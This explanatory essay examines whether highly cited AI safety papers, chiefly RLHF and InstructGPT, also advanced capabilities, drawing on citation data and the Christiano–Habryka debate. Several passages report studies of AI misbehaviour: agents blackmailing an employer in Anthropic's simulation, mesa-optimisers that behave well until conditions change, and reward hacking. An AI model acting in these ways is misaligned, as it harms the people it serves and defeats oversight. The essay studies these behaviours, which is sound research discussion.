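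OpenAlex doesn't always give low counts. For the all-time list, Nature found that OpenAlex and Dimensions, another large database, gave higher counts than the Web of Science, the older commercial index Nature used for its main ranking. The residual-networks paper had between 103,756 and 254,074 citations depending on the database, a factor of about 2.4. So the shortfall is worse for some AI papers than for others, and no single correction would convert OpenAlex counts to Google Scholar counts.

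Citation totals for individual researchers can also be wrong, as they are for Jan Leike, who worked on both RLHF papers. Rankless' *Jan Leike*, a profile built from OpenAlex data, gives him about 7,200 citations in total, well under half of the higher figure for InstructGPT alone. The more detailed part of the profile covers only 12 papers with 35 citations in total, and describes him as a scholar of artificial intelligence, the theory of computation and management science. That part counts only citations from other indexed papers that have themselves been cited, which lowers the number, but InstructGPT is still very unlikely to be one of the 12. Rankless says its data is limited by incomplete records and difficulty telling authors apart, among other things. A funder who relied on the detailed figures would miss nearly all the work Leike is known for.

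Rankings such as Paper Digest's, which put Ouyang and colleagues first for 2022 and Christiano and colleagues fifteenth for 2017, avoid some of these problems because they compare papers counted in the same way. The ranking uses citations in research papers and granted patents, according to Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) for the older paper. According to the company's list for a mobile computing conference, *Most Influential MOBICOM Papers (2026-03 Version)* (2026), software builds that list automatically and includes 15 papers for each year. If the NeurIPS lists are the same length, the 2017 paper was last on its list.

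Fifteenth place is still high because 2017 was an exceptional year for the conference, which included "Attention Is All You Need" and the paper on SHAP, a very popular tool for explaining a model's predictions. Neither ranking adds independent evidence, because both are based on citations, including citations from patents.

### Before and after ChatGPT

InstructGPT's citations came almost entirely after the launch of ChatGPT. In March 2023, about a year after the paper appeared and three months after the launch, the search company Zeta Alpha published a list of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022, using counts from Google Scholar (Zavrel, 2023, *Must read*). InstructGPT was not in the top five, and the fifth paper, on Google's PaLM language model, had 452 citations. InstructGPT therefore had at most 452, unless the compilers overlooked it. They added a few missing papers a few days later,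 but they are unlikely to have missed this one, since Zavrel discusses it by name in the first paragraph.

By May 2026 the count was 19,484, so at least 97% of the citations came in the last 38 months. They averaged about 500 a month, more than the paper received in its first year. If the later figure comes from a different database, the growth was probably larger than it looks, because Google Scholar's counts are usually the highest.

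Citations also lagged far behind use. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users in January 2023, when InstructGPT, the paper describing its training method, had a few hundred citations. Zavrel thought the real test of a research team's impact was whether its technology appeared in products, but used citations to look further because such fast adoption was rare.

Papers usually gather citations slowly in their first year because later authors need time to write and publish, so this growth is not a reliable measure of what ChatGPT did for RLHF. The 2017 paper is a better test because it had been out for five years when ChatGPT appeared. A sharp rise in its yearly citations after 2022 would be hard to attribute to its age.

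Some of the rise in the RLHF paper's citations would still come from growth in the whole field. Austin, in *Google Scholar names its most influential papers for 2025*, calls AI one of the biggest "citation magnets" in research. As more AI papers are published, nearly every well-known AI paper gets more citations. One way to allow for this is to compare the RLHF paper with another reinforcement-learning paper of the same age. In an invented example, the RLHF paper goes from 200 citations a year before ChatGPT to 1,200 a year after, while the comparison paper doubles from 300 to 600. If the RLHF paper had also doubled, it would have reached 400 a year, so general growth does not explain the other 800.

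"Hindsight Experience Replay", which OpenAI researchers presented at the same conference in 2017, is a better comparison than the 2017 paper on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm also from OpenAI. The method helps simulated robots learn from failed attempts by treating whatever they achieved as if it had been the goal, and it was not used to train InstructGPT. The comparison is imperfect, because the success of chatbots may have drawn people to reinforcement learning in general. PPO, however, was used in the last stage of InstructGPT's training, and Gehrmann credits the earlier work on summaries by Stiennon and colleagues with making it popular for generating text. ChatGPT will have raised the PPO paper's citation count too, so using that paper would hide much of the effect the comparison is meant to measure.

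If the 2017 paper gained more citations than a good comparison would predict, that would be strong evidence that the spread of chatbots brought it new citations, and perhaps new readers. The excess would not show why people cited the paper. Some of the new citations come from people making better products, and others from people worried about flaws in RLHF, who had much more reason to study it once millions of people were using chatbots trained with it. The excess also would not measure capability spillover, because another group might have published a similar method soon afterwards even without the paper.

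### Use that leaves no citation

Counts can also be too low, because authors stop citing an idea once it becomes familiar enough. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Van Noorden, Maher and Nuzzo gave it as a reason why some of the most important work in science, such as Einstein's special theory of relativity, has fewer citations than it might deserve.

In *Hidden citations obscure true impact in science* (2024), Xiangyi Meng, Onur Varol and Albert-László Barabási used machine learning to search the full text of papers for passages that clearly credit a discovery without citing the work that reported it. For influential discoveries, these hidden citations outnumbered the ordinary ones. RLHF probably receives hidden citations too, because the abbreviation is now so common that an author can write "we then applied RLHF" and expect every reader in the field to understand.

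Credit can also move to a later paper. An author who learned about RLHF from InstructGPT may cite only InstructGPT, although the idea of training a reward model on comparisons came from earlier work. The predecessors of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) lost credit in the same way, since someone who needs one reference for the idea now tends to cite the 2017 paper. As methods such as DPO replace the original procedure, some of the credit will move to the papers that introduced them.

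Companies' use of a method mostly doesn't show up in citation counts. OpenAI announced ChatGPT in a web post, and citation databases generally don't index those. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 cites the 2017 paper where it mentions RLHF, but gives almost no detail about how the training worked. GPT-4 was one of the most widely used AI systems of its time, yet the report added only one citation to the paper's count, the same as a student's preprint that mentions RLHF in passing.

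Patents, which Paper Digest includes in its rankings, capture a little of this use. But a patent requires a company to disclose its invention, so a company that treats its training methods as trade secrets has good reason not to apply for one. The uncited work can serve safety as well as commercial purposes. A company might use RLHF to make a model more pleasant to talk to, or to train it to refuse requests for help with a weapon, and publish nothing about either.

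## Whether highly cited safety papers in general lean towards capabilities

RLHF could be an exception among AI safety methods, since it happened to suit chatbots and its papers may owe their citations to ChatGPT. The broadest figures on the field come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research worldwide. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses data to the end of 2023, the average AI safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article.

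A few famous RLHF papers cannot explain that gap. ETO counted about 45,000 safety articles released between 2018 and 2023. If the average covers those articles, 12 extra citations each add up to 540,000, and it would take about 28 papers with as many citations as InstructGPT to supply them.

However, ETO's definition of safety is very broad. Its staff "tried to capture everything in the ballpark" and trained a machine-learning model to pick out the articles, which they warn it sometimes gets wrong. An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, lists prominent topics including data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from), algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning. A hospital researcher who wants to explain a diagnostic program's output may cite work on explainable machine learning, and that citation has little to do with either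 RLHF or more capable AI. The amount of research that counts as safety depends heavily on the definition. A narrower count from 2026 put it at just under 1% of the papers at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2023, while ETO puts it at about 2% of all AI research.

ETO's averages also do not adjust for an article's age. In the earlier edition, with data to 2022, safety articles averaged 33 citations. The drop to 28 probably reflects the large number of new articles from 2023, which had had little time to be cited. A bigger problem for this question is that the average combines papers whose methods companies adopted with papers that no company used, so it cannot show which group received the extra citations.

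### Capable models and company authors

One researcher looked more closely at the field in 2026, using a dataset of 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. They came from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, a regular survey of work in the field. The researcher wanted to know how far safety research depends on frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. An AI classifier, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave each contribution a score from 1 to 4 under written rules:

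1. The central result needed no experiments on AI models. Most such work consists of definitions and proofs.
2. Smaller, older or specialised models were enough.
3. More capable models strengthened the work, but the main finding or method also held on weaker ones.
4. The central result depended on a frontier model.

To earn a 4, a paper had to use a frontier model and contain evidence that a weaker model would not have been enough. For example, *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), in which OpenAI trained its reasoning model o1 to think through written safety rules before answering, earned a 4 because no weaker model in the paper established the main result.

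GPT-5.6 Sol scored 477 of the 521 contributions and found too little evidence to score the other 44. The researcher matched 409 of the 521 to citation counts from 18 August 2026 and divided each count by the paper's age in years. The top quarter had at least 45.8 citations a year, and 96 papers in that group had a score.

| Score | Dependence on capable models | All scored work | Top quarter by citations |
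|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | None, or weaker models were enough | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| 4 | A frontier model was necessary | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Highly cited papers therefore depended more on capable models, though nearly half did not need them. The increase in the bottom row rests on very few papers. Only 13 scored 4, and seven of those were in the top quarter, where chance would put two or three. The shift towards a score of 3 involves many more papers, but the scoring was least reliable there. When the researcher scored ten papers by hand, five scores matched the classifier's. The other five differed by one point, and the classifier's score was higher in four of them. When a sample of 100 papers was rescored under rules that favoured lower or higher scores, the share with a 3 varied between 30% and 40%. Such errors make the size of each group uncertain,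 but they would create a false link with citations only if the classifier overrated highly cited papers more than less cited ones.

Papers from frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, were also cited more. The labs had at least one author on 36.3% of the contributions with known affiliations, and on 52.0% of the highly cited ones. About 30% of the labs' papers reached the top quarter by citations, compared with about 16% of everyone else's. The true gap may be smaller, because the researcher had no citation count for 112 of the contributions, and databases often miss blog posts and reports, which independent safety researchers rely on heavily.

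A paper can need a capable model without making models more capable. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether AI agents in a simulated company would turn against their employer, for instance by blackmailing someone. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so in 79% of trials of the main scenario. The paper scored 3 because results from leading models strengthened a finding that weaker models had also shown, but its results don't help anyone build a better assistant. The 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues is too old for the dataset and would probably have scored 2, since it used small networks playing Atari, yet it led to the method that made chatbots useful. The scores are therefore only indirect evidence about capabilities. They place highly cited safety work closer to frontier models and the companies that build them, which can quickly put a useful method into a product.

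The companies' advantage also appears in a separate dataset. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities. They gathered 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Many papers had authors from several institutions, so they divided the credit by each institution's share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received half a paper and half of its citations.

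Counted this way, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 and Anthropic's 131, while no university averaged more than 30. These averages cover all generative AI research. For safety and reliability alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more total citations than any of the universities, and most of those citations were to work on alignment and testing. Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind had a similar lead in the number of safety papers.

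InstructGPT does not account for this result, because Strauss and colleagues' data included only OpenAI's web announcement of the paper, with no citation count. The paper had about 13,000 citations at the time, compared with 17,709 for all the OpenAI work in the dataset, so including it would have widened the companies' lead considerably.

It is harder to tell from these numbers whether the companies' highly cited safety work leans towards capabilities. Strauss and colleagues defined alignment to include making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", so a paper that only made a chatbot more helpful could count as safety research. They also say that applied alignment research helped bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to prominence, and their examples include InstructGPT and the earlier work on summaries by Stiennon and colleagues. This is their judgement, and they did not measure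 the link.

### Fame, money, publicity and topic

Well-known researchers attract citations whatever they write, and many of them work for large AI companies. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 benchmarks (standard tests) for the safety of language models, released in the two years after ChatGPT. They covered invented facts, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The study compared each benchmark's citations per day with the h-index of its most prominent author. (A researcher with an h-index of 40 has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each.) The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. Industry participation made no significant difference.

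Thirty-one benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate effect of industry affiliation. Prominent researchers may also do better work, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the result suggests that researchers' reputations account for some of the citations that seem to come from their company's name.

Newer tables from ETO, covering 2019 to 2024, are also evidence against a simple company effect. Safety articles with a Microsoft author averaged 99.7 citations, not far above Carnegie Mellon University's 90.3. Meta's average of 70.5 was almost the same as Stanford's 71.1, and IBM's was 45. The company with the most safety articles averaged far more, at 199.5 citations. ETO's broad definition includes many articles that Strauss and colleagues would have excluded, so the two sets of averages are not directly comparable, but both show large differences between companies.

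Money also helps a paper get cited. In the 2026 dataset, 64.2% of the papers with usable information tested both open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones, which stay on a company's servers. Among highly cited papers, the share was 72.0%. Papers that used only open models made up 25.8% of the total but 12.9% of the highly cited group. Running one experiment on many models costs more but makes the result relevant to more readers. A large company can also announce the paper on a website that journalists follow, as OpenAI and DeepMind did with the 2017 experiment.

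Strauss and colleagues found that, even after controlling for topic, a company paper's odds of being among the most-cited 1% were about 4.5 times a university paper's. They did not control for fame, computing budgets or publicity, any of which could explain much of the remaining gap.

A paper's topic still matters, because companies choose what to study. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback and 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations happen inside a model. None were about limiting harm from a model that its developers do not trust. Delaney and colleagues named three corporate incentives for safety research: reputation, regulation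 and usefulness, with RLHF as their example of usefulness.

The most plausible link between company authorship and capabilities is that a company gains twice from a safety topic that also improves its products, and a method that improves products interests many researchers outside safety. Interpretability fits this explanation less well, since the companies published a good deal of it although its commercial use was less obvious. Delaney and colleagues also point out that a company may hold back safety research that would help its competitors, so some of the work that did most for capabilities may be unpublished.

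Differences in topic can also produce the same figures. In the 2026 dataset, 62.5% of the papers on evaluations and benchmarks scored 3, because researchers who test how advanced models behave have to use those models. All 43 papers on theory scored 1 or 2. If evaluation and benchmark papers attract more citations than theory papers, highly cited work will look more dependent on capable models even if none of it makes a model better.

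### Three papers that other developers put to use

Individual papers give more direct evidence, because one can examine how people used them. A few papers with well-known histories can show how a pattern arises, but not how common it is.

Process supervision trains a model by giving feedback on each step of its reasoning, while the usual alternative, outcome supervision, gives feedback only on the final answer. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes to get 1/4. The answer happens to be right, so outcome supervision rewards it. Under process supervision, a person marks that step as wrong. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared the two methods at OpenAI and found process supervision significantly better. With it, their system solved 78% of a representative sample of problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.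 They also argued that process supervision was safer, because it directly rewards reasoning that people approve of, while a model trained on outcomes can learn to reach good answers by bad reasoning.

The safety argument and the performance gain thus both favored the same method, and the paper became very popular. Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICLR 2024 Paper* (2026) ranks it third among the 2024 papers at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. DAIR.AI, which runs courses on AI, credits it with directly influencing o1 and o3, OpenAI's early reasoning models. OpenAI has published too little about how it trained those models for outsiders to confirm this.

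Later practice has partly gone against the paper's advice, since reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often checks only whether the final answer is correct (outcome supervision). But Lightman and colleagues also released 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, and their 500 test problems became a standard test called MATH-500. Developers who report a MATH-500 score have good reason to cite the paper, even if they train only on final answers.

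Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces much of the human labelling in RLHF with judgements by a model. In the first of its two stages, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written list of principles, and rewrites it. The model is then trained on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes pairs of answers and a model picks the one that better fits the principles. Those choices train a reward model, and the rest proceeds as in ordinary RLHF. Anthropic's experiment produced an assistant that explained its objections to harmful requests instead of dodging them.

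Anthropic wrote in a short memo on its *Constitutional AI* method that it wanted models to be as useful as possible and also safe. The method suits both aims. The blog Astral Codex Ten explained when the paper appeared that having people rate thousands of answers is slow and expensive. A model's ratings cost much less, and they can be used for more than safety. A developer can replace a principle about avoiding harm with one about writing shorter answers or clearer code and leave everything else unchanged. Researchers call the general technique reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Anthropic used Constitutional AI to train its Claude models, and Strauss and colleagues include the paper among the alignment research that helped make the company's products prominent.

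TruthfulQA is one of the tests that Ouyang and colleagues gave InstructGPT, and a test cannot make a model more capable by itself. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A model that imitates human writing will tend to repeat these misconceptions. The best model they tried was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, even though larger models did better at almost everything else at the time.

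Developers soon used the questions to rank their models. From 2023, the AI company Hugging Face included TruthfulQA among the few tests it averaged to rank open models on its Open LLM Leaderboard. A higher score could therefore raise a model's public ranking, whether or not its developer cared about honesty. How far those scores simply follow general capability is a separate question. Paper Digest lists the paper as the most influential from the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main conference on language processing. In January 2025, three years after the test came into use, Evans posted an improved multiple-choice version.

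### Two papers with little to put into a product

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues, shaped how many safety researchers describe their subject. Training searches for a model that does well on some measure. Hubinger and colleagues asked what happens if that model is itself an optimiser, searching for actions that serve a goal of its own, which they called "mesa-optimisation". The model's goal might match the measure during training but not elsewhere, so the model could behave well until its circumstances changed.

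"Risks from Learned Optimization" gave researchers a vocabulary and a list of open questions, but no code to run. Its public repository, listed on the open-source project index Ecosyste.ms, holds the paper's source text, which an engineer cannot use to improve a chatbot. One reader reports more than 500 citations in notes on the paper but gives no source, so the number is only a rough guide. Citation counts may understate the paper's influence, because much of the discussion of mesa-optimisation took place on forums that citation databases do not cover.

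The paper by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, is more mathematical. Its subject is reward hacking, in which a system improves its score on an imperfect measure while doing worse at what people really wanted. Let J(π) be the true reward that a system expects to earn by following behaviour π, and P(π) the reward that it expects under the imperfect measure, or proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two behaviours, π₁ and π₂, for which

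P(π₂) > P(π₁) but J(π₂) < J(π₁)

If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward, and Skalse and colleagues call the proxy unhackable.

A hypothetical robot should clean a kitchen, a bedroom and a bathroom, each worth one point, but its designer rewards it only for the kitchen. If it cleans only the other two rooms, it earns 2 true points and 0 proxy points. If it switches to cleaning only the kitchen, its proxy reward rises to 1 and its true reward falls to 1. The proxy is hackable even though it contains no false information and only leaves something out. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system may choose among all possible behaviours, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases.

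That theorem is directly relevant to RLHF, and it fits what Stiennon and colleagues saw when they trained too hard against their reward model. But it describes a limit without offering a technique for overcoming it, so a company has little to adopt. The paper had 187 citations in August 2026, roughly a hundredth as many as InstructGPT.

Compared with other safety research, however, 187 citations is a lot. The paper has averaged about 48 a year since the preprint appeared in September 2022, just above the 45.8 that marked the top quarter of the 2026 dataset. The count may be too low, because a database may split the citations between the preprint, which has "Reward Hacking" in its title, and the conference version, which has "Reward Gaming". A safety paper with no evident product use can therefore be highly cited by the standards of its own field, but it is unlikely to get the thousands of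 citations that come from general machine learning.

### What the adopted papers share, and some exceptions

Like RLHF, process supervision and Constitutional AI each give other developers something they can reuse without sharing the original motive, such as a training procedure or a set of labels. Also like RLHF, they bring gains that users or customers notice. Process supervision leads to more correct answers, and Constitutional AI leads to a more helpful assistant for less money. TruthfulQA is reusable but doesn't improve anyone's model. Giving developers a score to publish was enough to bring it a very large audience.

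A reusable method does not guarantee many citations. The 2026 dataset includes a 2024 paper on latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal calculations during training to protect it against kinds of failure its developers have not foreseen. Anyone can apply the technique, and the researchers demonstrated it on three modest models, but customers will rarely notice when it stops an attack. The paper had 88 citations in August 2026, or about 36 a year, which is below the cutoff for the top quarter.

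*Agentic Misalignment* is an exception in the other direction. It had 156 citations little more than a year after Anthropic released it, a yearly rate well over twice the cutoff. It made no product better, so capability gains cannot explain its citations. Researchers had reason to cite it because it showed well-known models doing something alarming, and publicity and Anthropic's name probably helped.

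*Deliberative Alignment* is harder to classify. It had 289 citations after about 20 months, more than any other example here from the dataset, and OpenAI used the method in its reasoning models. Like RLHF, it was both highly cited and adopted by a company. But its main purpose is to make a model follow safety rules, and OpenAI reported that it made o1 harder to trick into giving harmful answers. It also made the model refuse fewer harmless requests, an improvement that customers would notice.

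## Whether capability use counts for or against a paper's safety value

*Deliberative Alignment* made OpenAI's reasoning models harder to misuse and more pleasant to use, and RLHF did something similar on a much larger scale. People who worry about AI risk disagree about how to judge such methods. Some see adoption as the safety benefit, while others see it as harmful because it speeds up dangerous capabilities. Others think adoption makes little difference because someone else would soon have developed the same method.

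The most detailed argument about this took place online in early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 experiment, defended his work on RLHF, and his main critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Christiano argued that RLHF helped safety and that others would have adopted it anyway.

### Christiano's defence of RLHF research

Christiano thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people rate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train the model to take actions they rate highly. He did not expect RLHF alone to be enough, partly because a system might behave well until it was powerful enough to do irreversible harm. But he thought researchers should get the basic version working first.

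He argued that this had several benefits. Researchers can learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by speculating, and few people will believe a warning that it won't solve some future problem if nobody has tried it. Much of the older alignment research was necessary only if RLHF needed an impractical amount of human feedback, so finding out whether it did helped researchers decide what to work on. Building RLHF also gave safety researchers engineering experience, and they would have little of it to put their own ideas into practice if they avoided everything useful to companies.

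Christiano then answered the main objections:

| Objection | His reply |
|---|---|
| RLHF makes AI more profitable, which speeds up dangerous capabilities | It mattered little to revenue at the time, imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and companies would have turned to RLHF once it mattered |
| Holding RLHF back would have bought time | People would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would then have been more abrupt |
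| RLHF hides problems that need deeper solutions | Researchers can still train models without it, and it helps them produce realistic failures to study |
| RLHF is more dangerous than training by imitation | This is probably false for equally useful models, but it needs experiments |
| Training on human judgements can never align powerful AI | If true, this would remove most of the benefits, but the arguments show only that failure is plausible |

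He also thought it unwise in principle to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

Christiano did not defend all uses of RLHF, and he warned against treating "RLHF progress" as "alignment progress". He said that researchers should be able to explain which important failure their work addresses. He was keen on work that prevents rare but very damaging mistakes, and on training models to give correct answers that people cannot easily check. He also wanted researchers to study cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers to users. By this standard, a paper that makes a chatbot's tone friendlier doesn't count as alignment progress just because it uses RLHF.

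### Habryka's objections and the effect of ChatGPT

Habryka replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that its effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

For two years before this, Habryka had argued that RLHF would remove a commercial bottleneck. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they said controversial things, and that developers could control this far more precisely with RLHF than by writing example conversations for a model to imitate.

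Christiano gave other reasons for ChatGPT's success. It was conversational, easy to use and available to anyone. The underlying model was much better than GPT-3, and the public hadn't noticed how far the technology had come. He thought a version trained only on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

They came closer to agreement on the money once they defined it. Christiano had called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but Habryka was using a broad definition under which total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion. The extra $10 billion was then an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano said he could probably accept. They still disagreed about how much sooner it would bring very powerful AI:

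| What sped AI up | Whose estimate | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| A 2–5% increase in total AI investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks, or less than a week if the increase lasted one year |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's estimate was higher partly because he thought the extra money would go more directly into building very powerful AI than most AI investment does. He guessed that this made the money three to five times as harmful per dollar. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much worse. He worried most that it had brought in more competitors, which he thought would make regulation harder.

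The table's first row and its last two measure different things. OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT free to the public was separate from the research behind it. If RLHF accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, Habryka's estimate for RLHF is 4–8 weeks, and the two men's estimates are closer than they first appear. All of these numbers are educated guesses, and they are most useful for showing that even the critic was talking about months rather than years.

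### The evidence from two OpenAI models and Bing

Christiano's evidence that RLHF added little came from two models that OpenAI offered to developers in 2022. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers and the newer text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. The direct comparisons he had seen suggested real but modest differences.

This comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI said its models might use different training data, so the newer model could have improved because of its data. The older model had also learned from human judgement, because the answers it imitated included model outputs that reviewers had rated highly. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of the reinforcement-learning step than for that of human feedback.

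Habryka pointed to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. Relying on an outside observer's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, he argued that it showed what a chatbot without RLHF looked like, and that nobody could build a viable business on one. Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained it badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had RLHF.

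Sydney is weak evidence for what RLHF adds, since nobody outside Microsoft knew how the company had trained it. But it shows why average scores can mislead. Two models may do about equally well on ordinary tasks, yet one may behave far worse when thousands of people try to provoke it. That difference matters a great deal to a company worried about its reputation.

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, returned to the dispute in *What just happened?* (2026) and sided with Habryka. He argued in part that raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Ngo describes the larger model as one that had already learned from example answers, but Ouyang and colleagues used ordinary GPT-3 in that comparison. A better test of Christiano's claim is their comparison of InstructGPT with a model that had only imitated examples, in which raters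 chose InstructGPT about 73% of the time. This substantial difference counts against the idea that imitation worked nearly as well, but it doesn't show how many people would have signed up for a slightly worse ChatGPT.

### Whether others would have done it anyway

Capability spillover depends on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the research. Christiano was sure that someone would have developed RLHF eventually. He named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, as someone who would have developed it or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman was partly motivated by safety. He wanted to see RLHF at an organisation with no links to Christiano's circle, and said that no capabilities-focused laboratory had it except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

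DeepMind's history gives Habryka some support. Ngo recounts that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, and that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Connected safety researchers were therefore behind early RLHF work at all three companies. This makes RLHF less likely to have been obvious to everyone, but it doesn't show how long others would have taken once they saw a reason to try.

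Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) disputes the "others would do it anyway" argument. Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote that few researchers were working at the cutting edge and that they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT, so a simple idea could easily have gone unused for years. It added that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration this way, the effects would add up. It also argued that progress compounds, so even a small early gain could bring a catastrophe much closer.

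The point about compounding is weaker than it sounds, as a critic who had worked on alignment at DeepMind showed in the discussion below *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. Suppose capability K grows exponentially and doubles every d years:

K(t) = K(0) × 2^(t/d)

If a discovery multiplies capability by m, every later milestone arrives earlier by

time gained = d × log₂(m)

With a doubling time of one year, a 10% improvement brings each milestone forward by 0.14 years, or about 50 days, whether the milestone is two years away or twenty. Conjecture replied that $2 billion of extra investment growing at 20% a year would be worth far more after ten years. It would grow to $12.4 billion, but if all other AI investment grew at the same rate, it would still be the same share of the total. Compounding would matter more if early progress raised the growth rate, for example by drawing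 in new companies, as Habryka feared.

Defending a safety paper with this argument also reduces the paper's credit for improving safety. If others would soon have developed RLHF, its safety benefits would soon have arrived too, and the research would be close to neutral overall. Christiano answered that the main effect of most science is to get something done sooner or in a different way. His team worked on RLHF before it had much commercial importance, and he thought this gave safety researchers a head start on the harder problems that came next.

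Ngo's strongest criticism is that the head start produced little and the next step essentially never came. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on supervising systems that people cannot easily judge, and neither went very far. He thinks that only debate, among the ambitious proposals RLHF was meant to lead to, has substantive theoretical results. This is one participant's account, and it leaves out Christiano's aim of giving researchers real failures to study, which RLHF has certainly done. But if the main case for a paper is the work it makes possible, critics can reasonably ask what that work has achieved.

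### Whether faster progress now means slower progress later

Christiano's other argument for neutrality concerns an "overhang", meaning unused potential that people could suddenly exploit. He said that without RLHF, the public would have underestimated language models for longer, and a later burst of investment would then have produced faster change with less warning. He also thought a year of safety research close to the arrival of dangerous AI would be worth more than a year in the early 2020s, because researchers would have more realistic systems to study and society would take the danger more seriously.

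Christiano gave an example in which making AI look a year more advanced today brings dangerous AI only half a year closer. The world then loses one year of preparation now and gets half a year back later. If time later is twice as valuable, the gain and the loss cancel out. Even so, Christiano did not think faster progress was good in 2023. He guessed that it had changed from beneficial to harmful around the time of GPT-3.

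The argument works only if something else holds progress back later. Ngo objects that people used it to justify speeding up one input after another, including algorithms, investment and public awareness, until hardly any limits were left. He notes that AI investment accounted for 39% of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025, so even the supply of computing hardware now looks like a weaker limit. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025) makes a related charge against the safety-minded researchers who founded that company. Ngo says he isn't confident that faster progress has been bad for the world, but he complains that a group that set out to favour safety over capabilities ended up advancing capabilities and was slow to admit it.

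### A formula for the cost of spillover

Christiano replied to Conjecture that the debate needed numbers, and offered a simple formula for the cost of capability spillover as a share of the benefit of safety research:

cost / benefit = A × B × C

- **A** is the number of researchers working on catastrophic AI risk, divided by the number of all AI researchers. He used 1% or 10%, depending on the definition.
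- **B** is how much these researchers speed up capabilities when they choose safety projects without worrying about spillover, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- **C** is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. He used 10.

When A = 10%, a month of safety research also moves capabilities forward by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 months, or about seven hours, because the safety researchers make up a tenth of the field and do a tenth as much for capabilities as they could. Each month of faster capabilities cancels ten months of safety progress, so those seven hours cancel 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 months of safety progress, or 10% of the benefit.

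The result changes completely with B. Keeping C at 10 gives:

| B | Cost if A is 1% | Cost if A is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% of the benefit | 10% of the benefit |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

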